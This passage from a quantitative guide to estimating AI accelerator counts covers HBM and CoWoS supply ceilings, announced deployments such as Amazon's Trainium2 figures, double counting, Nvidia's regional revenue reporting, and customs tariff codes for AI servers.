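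A share above 100% would mean that the designers had used more than existed, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. If both CoWoS and HBM came out above 100%, the most likely causes would be a chip count that is too high or a packaging yield that is too low, because those affect both. If only HBM did, the estimator should first check the price per gigabyte, the memory per chip and the size of the market. In a single quarter, a wrong lag alone could push the share above 100%. Epoch AI estimates that the designers used 99% of the CoWoS supply in the first quarter of 2025, and many of its simulation runs for that quarter exceed 100%. For the full year, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the probability of exceeding the supply at roughly 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM.

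A share below 100% is weaker evidence, because the remainder could be idle capacity, other companies' chips or an error in the estimate. Sometimes the remainder has a good explanation. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to China that December, just before US export controls took effect. If each stack held 16 gigabytes, they were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion in total, and the midpoint of that range is more than half of the unexplained amount. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter.

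The HBM ceiling calculated above applies 2025 market shares to December 2024, so it does not account for the Chinese stockpiling. Nvidia could not have bought the memory that went to China, so the ceiling is probably about 200,000 Blackwells too high.

### Why the shortage moved from packaging to memory

At the start of 2025 the four designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC then expanded capacity faster than the designers increased their use, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

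Newer chips need more memory per CoWoS wafer. A wafer holds 28 H100s with 2,240 gigabytes of HBM in total, or 16 B300s with 4,608 gigabytes. Much of that increase came before Blackwell, since a wafer of H200s already needed 3,948 gigabytes. But with TSMC also packaging many more wafers, Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, while the HBM market doubled.

Nvidia could grow faster than the market partly because export controls had largely removed Chinese buyers, which was a one-time gain. The four designers now use almost all the HBM, so their combined use can grow only about as fast as the memory makers expand supply.

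Logic wafers were easier to obtain because phone and computer makers use most of them. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers in 2025 than the four AI chip designers combined. Epoch AI argues that AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for wafers, whereas getting more HBM or CoWoS meant waiting for new factories. Logic wafers are likely to become scarcer as more accelerators, including Nvidia's Rubin, move to 3 nanometers.

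### Updating the ceilings for 2026

Forecasts of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 rose repeatedly. An early DIGITIMES forecast was 88,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and Epoch AI's model uses 90,000 to 110,000. iTiger's *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* reports that the bank raised its forecast from 100,000 to a range of 120,000 to 130,000. In June, TrendForce (2026) cited estimates of 120,000 to 140,000, plus 50,000 to 60,000 a month of new capacity at other packaging companies.

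If TSMC's capacity grew steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month, it could package 1.2 million wafers in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Epoch AI's older figures give just over 1 million. Before using either total as a ceiling, it helps to check whether the chip count includes accelerators packaged by other companies, because leaving out those companies' capacity could make a correct count look impossible.

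Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a DigiTimes report that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026. At 16 packages per wafer and an 80% yield, that is enough for 10.2 million to 10.9 million Blackwell-sized chips. At the October quarter's rate, estimated earlier at 1.8 million to 2 million chips, Nvidia would sell only 7 million to 8 million in a year. The reservation is therefore too large to be a close check on the revenue count. Nvidia may not use all of it, some of the chips will be sold in 2027, and Rubin may need more wafer area per chip.

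Packaging was still scarce in 2026 despite the expansion. TrendForce reported a gap of around 20% between CoWoS supply and demand in June, which investors expected to narrow to about 10% by the end of the year.

If HBM sales continued at the rate of the last quarter of 2025, $11.2 billion, they would total about $45 billion in 2026. This is a cautious starting point because it leaves out any growth in production or prices. Epoch AI wrote in May that all three suppliers were effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. Some customers had offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines.

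Nvidia's purchase commitments point to much more spending, but they cover several years. Boardroom Alpha put them at $50.3 billion in late 2025, and they rose to $119 billion in April 2026 and $279 billion in July. Nvidia attributed the July increase mainly to memory. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives a total of $390 billion by October. Only $92 billion of the July total was due by January 2027, and it included manufacturing capacity and other parts as well as memory. Treating the whole commitment as one year's HBM supply would raise the ceiling several times over.

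Rising memory prices create another problem for 2026 estimates, because Epoch AI measures HBM supply in dollars. If the average price rose from $15 to $20 per gigabyte, $45 billion would buy 2.25 billion gigabytes instead of 3 billion. An estimator who updated the market size but kept the old price would overstate the number of chips by a third. A supply figure in gigabytes would avoid this, but the supplier disclosures Epoch AI uses are in dollars.

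TSMC's output in the last quarter of 2025 was equivalent to 3.9 million logic wafers a year across the 3- and 5-nanometer families, 1.6 million of them at 3 nanometers. iTiger reports that TSMC also decided to add 20,000 wafers a month of 3-nanometer capacity after Huang visited Taiwan to secure supply for Rubin. If Rubin has two dies of about the same size and yield as Blackwell's, a full year of that extra capacity would be enough for about 3.5 million Rubins. An upper limit on Rubin production should count only 3-nanometer wafers, because wafers from the older process can't replace them.

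Another input may sometimes be scarcer than these three. In November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the base layers that the interposers attach to. If substrates become scarcer than memory or packaging, all three ceilings will be too high.

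## Using the chip counts that buyers and operators announce

Supply figures set an upper limit on the number of accelerators. Announcements by the companies that buy and run them can set a lower limit without relying on estimates of chip prices. However, companies write these announcements for investors and customers, and often leave out information needed for an estimate.

### How to read an announced number

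The estimator should find the original statement and answer five questions:

1. Who is speaking, and about whose chips? A company's filing about its own chips is better evidence than a rival's estimate of them.
2. What is the unit? It could be packages, dies, H100-equivalents or even gigawatts of electrical power.
3. Has the company ordered the chips, received them or switched them on?
4. What date or period does the number cover? A total held on one day can't simply be added to the number received over a year.
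5. Who owns the chips? The company announcing them may only be renting them.

The original announcement matters because the wording changes as others repeat it. Amazon (2026) wrote in February that 1.4 million of its second-generation Trainium2 chips had "landed", but Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* used "deployed", which sounds more like chips in operation. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, gave 1.4 million as the total for three generations of Trainium. Later reports can also omit the date of a count. A New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) said in July 2026 that data centers held about 20 million AI chips, citing Epoch AI. That was probably Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, which also included chips that were not yet running.

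### Seven announcements

The table applies the questions to seven announcements. The Amazon and Anthropic rows come from Amazon's February and April releases (Amazon, 2026). Epoch AI quotes Meta's plan and collects the SpaceX and OpenAI figures from company statements.

| Announcement | Stage | Date or period | Owner | Chips to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: 1.4 million Trainium2 | Delivered, perhaps running | February 2026 | Amazon | 1.4 million |
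| Amazon: over 2.1 million AI chips | Delivered | 12 months to April 2026 | Amazon | Overlaps with the row above |
| Amazon: over 1 million Nvidia GPUs | Planned | From 2026 | Amazon | None yet |
| Meta: 340,000 Hoppers | Planned | 2024 | Meta | None without confirmation |
| SpaceX: 230,000 GPUs at its Colossus 1 site | Running | End of 2025 | SpaceX | 230,000 |
| OpenAI: 1.9 gigawatts | Running | End of 2025 | Cloud companies | About 1.1 million, already in the owners' counts |
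| Anthropic: up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium | Mostly planned | No end date | Amazon | None beyond Amazon's count |

Meta also planned to have total computing power equivalent to 600,000 Hoppers by the end of 2024. That total includes chips Meta already had, so it should not be added to the 340,000.

OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts has to be converted from power to chips. Epoch AI uses 1,453 watts per Hopper and 2,090 watts per Blackwell, including a share of the networking and other computer equipment. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.5 Hoppers for every Blackwell, which averages 1,710 watts per chip, so 1.9 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million chips. If the 1.9 gigawatts also covered cooling and other building systems, the count would fall to between 650,000 and 1 million. Epoch AI gives this reading only a 10% chance, partly because it would imply surprisingly little computing power.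 A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI gets from power.

Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement covers "current and future generations" of Trainium. All the Trainium2 chips Amazon had in February would draw only about 1.2 gigawatts, so most of the chips in the agreement must still be to come.

### How Epoch AI overestimated Trainium2

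When Epoch AI first published a Trainium2 estimate, in early January 2026, Amazon had not yet announced a total. Epoch AI therefore started with two data centers that Amazon had built as part of Project Rainier, its program to supply Anthropic. It estimated the number of chips at the two sites from satellite data and Amazon's statements, then divided by the share of all Trainium2 chips that it thought they held:

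*all Trainium2 chips = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of all Trainium2 chips*

Its site estimates for the end of 2025 are 714,000 chips in Indiana (90% interval 500,000 to 1 million) and 320,000 in Mississippi (190,000 to 540,000), which add up to 1.03 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* put Anthropic's deployments at "perhaps about 50%" of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing 1.03 million by 50% gives a total of 2.1 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's published estimate of the total was 2.5 million, which would require either a 41% share for Anthropic or about 1.25 million chips at the two sites.

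Amazon announced its figure of 1.4 million chips on February 5, and on March 23 Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said "over 1.4 million" on the earnings call, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*, so the figure is a minimum. It also seems to describe early February rather than the end of December, which would make it slightly too high for 2025. But if "landed" meant running, the figure left out chips that Amazon had received but not installed. Because these two errors would work in opposite directions, Epoch AI kept 1.4 million for the end of 2025, with an uncertainty of perhaps 10%.

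If the site estimates were right, the two sites held 74% of all Trainium2 chips, much more than Epoch AI had assumed. There was already evidence for a high share. Amazon had reported that Trainium2 revenue grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after Rainier began operating. SemiAnalysis had reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer and used far more of the chips than Amazon did. Because the total is calculated by dividing by the share, assuming a lower share such as 50% produces a higher total, even though it may have looked cautious.

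Epoch AI later split the share into two parts:

| | Lower shares | Higher shares |
|---|---|---|
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips | 70% | 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips | 60% | 90% |
| The two sites' share of all Trainium2 chips | 42% | 77% |
| Total, with 1.03 million chips at the sites | 2.5 million | 1.35 million |

Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the site counts, gives 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The interval barely includes Amazon's figure of 1.4 million. If the distribution is roughly log-normal, the simulation implies about a 9% chance of a total that low or lower. The comparison is also a weak test, because Epoch AI wrote up this version after Amazon's announcement. An interval of the same relative width around the original estimate of 2.5 million would have run from 1.7 million to 3.6 million and excluded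 Amazon's figure.

Epoch AI's site counts may have been wrong as well as the share. Amazon's February release also put Project Rainier at "500,000+" chips. If that number was current and covered both sites, they held only about 36% of the total, and the error was in the site counts. But the number was probably old, because The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* (2025) reported that Jassy had already given the figure of 500,000 in the autumn, with a plan to reach 1 million by the end of the year.

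Anthropic's share of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips is still unclear. daily.dev reports that Anthropic's Claude models run on over 1 million of them, which would be at least 71%. Epoch AI's more recent calculation from power figures gives 58%, or about 800,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites held more chips than that, but Anthropic may not be the only user of the Mississippi site.

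A supply-side forecast would have been a useful warning. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted from packaging allocations that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that 2025 production was about four times 2024 production, which implies roughly 275,000 chips in 2024 and just under 1.4 million for the two years. The forecast was old and could easily have been wrong, but a gap of more than a million chips was a good reason to recheck the share.

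The correction removed 1.1 million chips, about 5% of Epoch AI's world total. Older accelerators are now a bigger source of uncertainty in Amazon's chip count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon deployed between 200,000 and 1 million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024, which would bring Amazon's total to between 1.6 million and 2.4 million. They affect the estimate of computing power less, because each older chip has only about 30% of the computing power of a Trainium2. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which had only just launched.

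### Using announcements as a floor

Adding up the chips that companies say they have received gives a minimum for the worldwide total, provided no chip is counted twice. By March 2026, Amazon had announced 1.4 million Trainium2s, and Meta had announced "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, which means at least 200,000. SpaceX had 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, another 110,000 running at Colossus 2 by October 2025. These total 1.94 million, about a tenth of the roughly 20 million accelerators that Epoch AI estimates for the end of 2025.

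Adding Nvidia's disclosed 7 million Hopper and Blackwell packages raises the floor considerably, to 8.6 million. This total leaves out the separate count of SpaceX's GPUs, which are Nvidia chips already included in the 7 million. The floor is still less than half of Epoch AI's total because Google does not disclose its TPU volumes, and Nvidia's figure excludes China, older chips and everything shipped after October 2025. It is high enough to rule out an estimate of 6 million accelerators, but not to show that 20 million is too high.

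A floor based on satellite images should use the low end of the range. For the two Rainier sites, that would be about 690,000 chips rather than 1.03 million.

### Scaling from one buyer to the world

An estimator who knows how many chips one company bought, and what share of all purchases that was, can estimate the total:

*total sales = one buyer's purchases ÷ that buyer's share of all purchases*

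Meta's plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers in 2024 is a good example. Analysts estimated that Meta provided about 9.5% of Nvidia's total revenue. That total includes gaming chips, which Meta presumably didn't buy, and sales to China, where Nvidia sold the H20 instead. Data-center products were about 88% of Nvidia's revenue, and China accounted for about 13%. Removing other products and then China raises Meta's share and lowers the estimate:

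| Revenue used for the share | Meta's share | Implied Hopper sales outside China |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia revenue | 9.5% | 3.6 million |
| Data-center revenue | 10.8% | 3.1 million |
| Data-center revenue outside China | 12.4% | 2.7 million |

The last figure matches Epoch AI's estimate of about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024. Epoch AI divides 340,000 by that estimate to get a Meta share of 12.5%. Using that share to estimate total sales would be circular, since it would give 2.7 million whatever the actual total was.

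The analysts' estimates of Meta's share of total revenue ranged from 8.4% to 10%. After the same adjustments, these give 3.1 million and 2.6 million Hoppers, so the share adds an error of about 9% in either direction. Suppose that Meta's actual purchases were within 10% of its plan. If the two errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

*√(9%² + 10%²) ≈ 13%*

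The estimate is then 2.7 million, with a range of 2.4 million to 3.1 million. Meta probably also paid less per chip than smaller buyers. A 10% discount would make its share of chips 13.8% and lower the central estimate to 2.5 million.

A bigger problem is that Meta never confirmed carrying out the plan. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought only 224,000 Hoppers that year, which would reduce the total to 1.8 million.

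Scaling one buyer's chip count up to a total works best when the buyer is large. Underestimating the buyer's share by one percentage point makes the total 9% too high if the true share is 12%, but 50% too high if it is 3%. Microsoft would be the best starting point, since Epoch AI puts it at about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, but companies rarely disclose how many Nvidia chips they buy.

Reversing the same calculation can test an announcement. Up to about 1 million of the 2.1 million chips that Amazon received in the year to April 2026 were not Trainiums, and most of those were presumably Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's hardware revenue in its four quarters to April was about $183 billion, enough for 4.6 million to 5.5 million Blackwells at the average prices used earlier. Amazon accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, and applying that share to the Blackwell estimate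 implies only 420,000 to 500,000 GPUs.

One explanation is that Trainiums made up over three-quarters of the 2.1 million, which would still fit Amazon's phrase "more than half". Amazon would then have received about 800,000 Trainiums in the first four months of 2026, at nearly twice the monthly rate Epoch AI estimates for late 2025. Another is that Amazon counted each Blackwell as two GPUs, as Jensen Huang does. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely because it doesn't require such a jump in deliveries, but the first is also possible because Trainium3 production was growing.

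### When several companies announce the same chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), so the chips they rent are already counted in the cloud companies' totals. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s, for example, include the 1 million that run Claude, and adding the two figures would give 2.4 million chips when only 1.4 million exist. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding these to a world total of 20 million would overstate the total by about 15%.

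More than two companies can announce the same chips. Suppose a financing vehicle, a company set up to borrow money and buy equipment, buys 100,000 GPUs and leases them to a cloud company, which rents them to an AI developer. All three could truthfully announce 100,000 GPUs, and someone adding up the press releases would count 300,000.

To avoid counting chips twice, an estimator can keep one record for each group of chips, with its location, model, owner and tenant, and add up only the chips in those records. This works better than leaving out every company that rents chips from others, because some of those companies also own many. Google, for example, has a large stock of its own TPUs but also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX from October 2026. Where the location is unknown, the estimator can use the owner's count and ignore the tenant's. If a financing vehicle legally owns the chips,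 the estimator can use either its count or the cloud company's for a world total, but not both.

Such a record also keeps analysts from counting new rental agreements as new chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which gave it about 280,000 more H100-equivalents but added nothing to the world's total.

### Publicity and announced totals

Companies have an incentive to announce large numbers, and the number of chips planned is usually larger than the number already running. SemiAnalysis described Project Rainier as a cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s while Amazon was still building it. Amazon may well have reached its later target of 1 million by the end of 2025, but an estimator should not count that many chips as installed based on the plan alone.

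Figures from a company's rivals can also be biased. The best available figure for Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had a reason to make Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI uses a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Spending data suggests that the memo may not have understated Anthropic's capacity. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity by the memo's figures, but reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year.

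Companies can also change which number they publish. In July 2026, the highlights of Amazon's results (Amazon, 2026) gave a revenue rate of over $25 billion a year for its chips business but no chip count. That business also includes Graviton processors and Nitro chips, which are not accelerators, so analysts can't convert the revenue into a number of Trainium chips.

In October, Jassy told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year, only slightly more than the 2.1 million that Amazon received in the year to April. Either Amazon's pace had barely changed, despite a large increase in its capital spending, or the two figures count different things.

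## Where revenue is recorded and where the chips go

The counts so far are for the whole world, but people often want a national figure, such as the number of accelerators in the United States or China. Nvidia reports its revenue by country in its quarterly filings. The country listed is often not the one where the chips run, so multiplying the world total by each country's share of revenue usually gives the wrong answer.

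### One order in five places

Suppose a US cloud company wants 10,000 Blackwells for a data center in Malaysia. It orders finished servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer. The manufacturer buys the GPUs from Nvidia, asks for the bill to go to its office in Singapore, and has the chips sent to its factory in Mexico. An analyst could assign the sale to any of five countries:

| Basis | Country in this example | Where an estimator meets it |
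|---|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore | Nvidia's filings until mid-2025 |
| Direct customer's headquarters | Taiwan | Nvidia's filings since late 2025 |
| Shipping destination | Mexico | Customs records |
| Final owner's headquarters | United States | Counts of chips by owner |
| Data center | Malaysia | Satellite images and building permits |

At the average Blackwell price used earlier, the order is worth about $394 million. Nvidia would once have recorded that revenue under Singapore and would now record it under Taiwan. Neither method would attribute any of it to Malaysia, where the chips run.

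The country under which Nvidia records a sale also depends on who places the order. Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy through a direct customer. Large cloud companies can be both. If the US company had bought the GPUs itself and hired the Taiwanese manufacturer only to build the servers, Nvidia would now record the sale under the United States, although the chips would end up in the same building.

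### From billing address to headquarters

Nvidia changed how it assigns revenue to locations in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on October 26, 2025. The older figures were based on where Nvidia sent the bill. Nvidia explained in that quarter's filing that this was often a customer's central invoicing office, "even though our products were almost always shipped elsewhere". The new figures use the location of the customer's headquarters, and in its filing for July 2026 Nvidia specified that this means the direct customer.

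Nvidia has reported the quarter ended April 27, 2025 on both bases. The billing figures below come from its original 10-Q for that quarter, and the headquarters figures come from the 10-Q it filed a year later.

| | By billing address | By customer headquarters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.7 billion | $25.7 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| Taiwan | $7.2 billion | $7.6 billion | +$0.5 billion |
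| China, including Hong Kong | $5.5 billion | $9.7 billion | +$4.1 billion |
| Singapore | $9.0 billion | Included in the next row | |
| All other countries | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion | −$9.6 billion, with Singapore |
| Total | $44.1 billion | $44.1 billion | None |

China's revenue figure rose by 75%, although no chips moved. The changes are net amounts, so they don't show exactly which Singapore bills belonged to customers from which country. But the combined figure for Singapore and the other countries fell by 90%, so most of the money billed to Singapore must have come from companies headquartered in the United States, China or Taiwan.

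### Singapore

Singapore is the clearest example of a place where Nvidia bills for far more than it delivers. According to Voronoi (2025), a data publisher, Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of revenue there in fiscal 2025. That was 18% of its total revenue and more than it recorded in either Taiwan or China. Nvidia said customers used Singapore mainly for central invoicing and that shipments there were less than 2% of revenue, which would be at most $2.6 billion.

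Singapore's government gave an even lower figure. In February 2025, members of parliament asked about reports that export-controlled chips were reaching Chinese companies through Singapore. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, answered that physical deliveries to the country were less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). In follow-up answers, he said that in a single quarter Nvidia had billed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1% (Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng*, 2025).

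These percentages match Nvidia's quarter ended October 27, 2024, when its revenue was $35.1 billion. Nvidia therefore billed about $7.7 billion to Singapore and delivered at most $0.35 billion of products there. If all of the products had been H100s at the 2024 middle price of $28,300, Nvidia would have billed about 273,000 chips to Singapore and delivered at most 12,000 there.

Nvidia and Singapore both had reasons to play down the country's role, since US officials were worried about smuggling. Their figures are still fairly convincing because Nvidia made similar statements in its filings, where a false statement could have legal consequences. TrendForce reported that Nvidia's filing for the October 2024 quarter described shipments to Singapore as insignificant.

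However, more chips could be running in Singapore than the delivery figures show. If Nvidia ships a GPU to a factory in Taiwan and the finished server then goes to a data center in Singapore, Nvidia's shipping records would list Taiwan as the destination. Tan did not say whether the government's checks covered such servers.

Even chips physically in Singapore may belong to foreign companies. Tan said most local demand for advanced chips came from US cloud and internet companies such as Meta, Amazon and Google. Their GPUs there would count as American in an estimate by owner and as Singaporean in an estimate by location.

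In Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress said that orders from US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the H100, H200 and Blackwell revenue billed to Singapore. Because this figure is based on who ordered the chips, it doesn't show that they went to the United States. It also covers only some products. The version in the 10-Q applies to data-center chips above an export-control threshold and doesn't include the H20 in its list of examples.

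The recast figures suggest that the excluded products made up a large part of the Singapore total. If nearly all of the $9.0 billion billed there in the April 2025 quarter had come from US companies, the US figure should have risen by about that much when Nvidia changed its method. It rose by only $4.9 billion, while China's rose by $4.1 billion. Most likely, Chinese companies had Nvidia bill their Singapore offices for H20s, gaming chips or other products outside the 99% statement. Nvidia could legally sell H20s to Chinese companies until April 9, 2025, so this is not evidence of smuggling.

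Another mistake is to mix figures from different periods. During the same parliamentary session, MP Jamus Lim compared about $7 billion of Singapore revenue with Nvidia's total of $91 billion and concluded that Singapore's share was around 20%. The $91 billion covered nine months, while the $7 billion was roughly one quarter's revenue. His share was about right for the quarter, but dividing the two figures he quoted gives about 8%.

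### What the regional figures can support

Changing the method of assigning revenue to countries doesn't change total revenue, so it doesn't affect the worldwide chip counts in the earlier sections.

The regional figures can also show how sales to each group of direct customers changed over time, provided that all the periods use the same basis. Nvidia (2026) recalculated fiscal 2024 and 2025 in its latest annual report, so three years are available by headquarters:

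| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $31.5 billion | $77.5 billion | $149.6 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.9 billion | $23.6 billion | $42.3 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $12.3 billion | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Other | $2.1 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion |

Revenue from China fell by 21% in fiscal 2026. Using the fiscal 2025 figure from that year's original annual report, which was the $17.1 billion billed to China, would give a 15% increase instead. The same mistake would put US revenue growth at 144% instead of 93%.

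The figures don't measure how many accelerators a country has. In the quarter ended July 26, 2026, customers headquartered in China bought $7.9 billion of Nvidia products. According to Nvidia, the H200s it shipped to China under US licenses brought in less than 1% of Data Center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. That leaves at least $7.0 billion of other products. Nvidia's worldwide revenue outside data centers was only $7.2 billion, and Chinese companies surely didn't buy nearly all of that, so they must also have bought data-center products other than those H200s, probably worth billions of dollars. Some may have been networking equipment, and some may have been GPUs that Chinese server manufacturers built into machines for customers elsewhere. Treating the whole $7.9 billion as accelerators in China would be a serious overestimate.

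The US figure has a similar problem. Dell and Supermicro are American, so Nvidia counts its sales to them as US revenue even when they ship the finished servers abroad.

### Correcting the figures

An estimator can get closer to the final owners, though not all the way to the data centers, by using the notes that Nvidia publishes with its regional table:

1. Put all periods on the headquarters basis, using Nvidia's recalculated figures for earlier years.
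2. Remove revenue from outside data centers. The regional table covers the whole company, including gaming chips.
3. Reassign the sales that went through Taiwanese manufacturers to the regions of their end customers.
4. Compare the result with Nvidia's figures for its largest direct customers.
5. Convert each region's revenue into chips using the prices of the models sold there.
6. Assign chips to a country only where there is evidence about the data centers themselves.

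For the third step, Nvidia estimates that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 86% of Data Center revenue from companies headquartered in Taiwan in the October 2025 quarter, and 76% in fiscal 2026 as a whole. If data-center products made up the same proportion of Nvidia's Taiwan revenue all year, the average for the other three quarters was about 71%. The share varies quite a lot, so an estimator shouldn't apply the 86% to other quarters.

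The first two quarters of fiscal 2027 show why this correction is needed. Revenue from US companies fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, while revenue from Taiwanese companies rose from $12.0 billion to $27.0 billion. The calculation below assumes that data-center products made up the same share of revenue in every region, about 92%, and that 76% of Taiwan's data-center revenue was for US and European end customers.

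| | Quarter ended April 26, 2026 | Quarter ended July 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US companies' share of total revenue | 78% | 62% |
| Data Center revenue from US companies | $58.8 billion | $55.6 billion |
| Data Center revenue from Taiwanese companies | $11.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Part of Taiwan's revenue for US and European end customers | $8.4 billion | $19.0 billion |
| US companies plus that part | $67.2 billion | $74.6 billion |
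| Share of Data Center revenue | 89% | 84% |

The apparent 16-point fall in the US share shrinks to about 6 points. Using 71% or 86% instead of 76% changes the July result to 82% or 87%. The assumption about data-center products is probably less accurate, since Taiwanese companies also make many of the world's gaming cards. Nvidia's estimate combines the United States and Europe, so the last row isn't a figure for the United States alone.

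Customer concentration gives some independent information about who the buyers were. In the April 2026 quarter, Nvidia's three largest direct customers provided 21%, 17% and 16% of its revenue, or about $17.1 billion, $13.9 billion and $13.1 billion. All three must have been headquartered in the United States, because each spent more than the $12.0 billion that all Taiwanese customers spent together, and Chinese customers spent even less.

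In the July quarter, only one direct customer provided more than 10% of revenue, at 16%. It can't have been the largest customer from the April quarter, because that company would have provided about 18% of revenue for the half-year, and Nvidia listed no customer above 16% for that period. The April customer's spending therefore fell from about $17 billion to less than $9.6 billion.

An American customer may have started to buy through Taiwanese manufacturers, or it may have bought less. Nvidia's revenue from the largest cloud and internet companies grew by 13% between the two quarters, which makes a change in how they bought somewhat more likely. A fall in US revenue is therefore weak evidence that fewer chips went to American owners.

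This kind of deduction doesn't always work. In the October 2025 quarter, Nvidia's largest direct customer provided 22% of revenue, or $12.5 billion. Taiwanese customers spent $13.8 billion in total, so that customer could have been Taiwanese or American. Nvidia also warns that its percentages for different periods may refer to different companies, so an estimator should check that the amounts are consistent before assuming they refer to the same customer.

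Converting revenue into chip counts requires regional prices because countries buy different models. In the April 2025 quarter, for example, the H20 brought in about 10% of Nvidia's total revenue. Multiplying the worldwide chip count by that share would miss more than two-thirds of the H20s counted earlier.

After these corrections, the hypothetical order at the start of this section would count as American, which is right for an estimate by owner. Counting it under Malaysia, in an estimate by location, would require evidence about the site, such as a building permit or an announcement by the cloud company. Without such evidence, the estimator can still report the chips under their owner's country and list their location as unknown.

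## Reading customs statistics on servers and accelerators

Customs statistics track where goods go, whereas Nvidia's regional figures are based on the customer. Customs statistics also cover every brand of accelerator, so they are good public evidence of which country a server entered. Their main weakness is that customs offices classify the whole machine, not the chips inside it. According to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips in 2023, or 3% of world chip imports. That figure excludes the many chips that arrive inside other products.

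### Which codes carry AI hardware

Customs offices classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of numbered product codes. The first four digits of a code are its heading, and the first six identify a narrower group of products. The United States, Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia use the same six-digit codes. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (De Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI hardware with three of these codes. The descriptions below also draw on *Tariff Armageddon* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025).

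| Code | AI hardware | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | Complete servers and racks | Ordinary servers, desktops, workstations |
| 8471.80 (other units of computers) | Nvidia's HGX boards, which hold several GPUs | Docking stations, thin clients |
| 8473.30 (parts and accessories) | GB200 boards, accelerator cards | Motherboards, memory modules, cables, power supplies |

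Each country adds its own digits after the sixth digit of a tariff code. In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement*, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) ruled that a complete GB300 NVL72 rack belongs under 8471.50.0150. A vendor's report, *GPU Market December 2024* (2024), gives 8473.30.1180 as the main code for GPUs. The last four digits of both codes are specific to the United States, so anyone who needs the same detail for Taiwan, Mexico or Malaysia has to look it up in that country's tariff schedule.

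The United States also has a code for GPUs as bare chips, 8542.31.0040, but it is a poor basis for a count. De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most GPUs are already on boards or in servers when they leave Asia.

Adding the three codes together is safer than relying on one. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan both recorded about $13 billion of trade with each other under the three codes combined. The United States recorded most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two. Comparing only 8471.50 would have wrongly suggested a large gap between the two countries' records.

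### What the records contain

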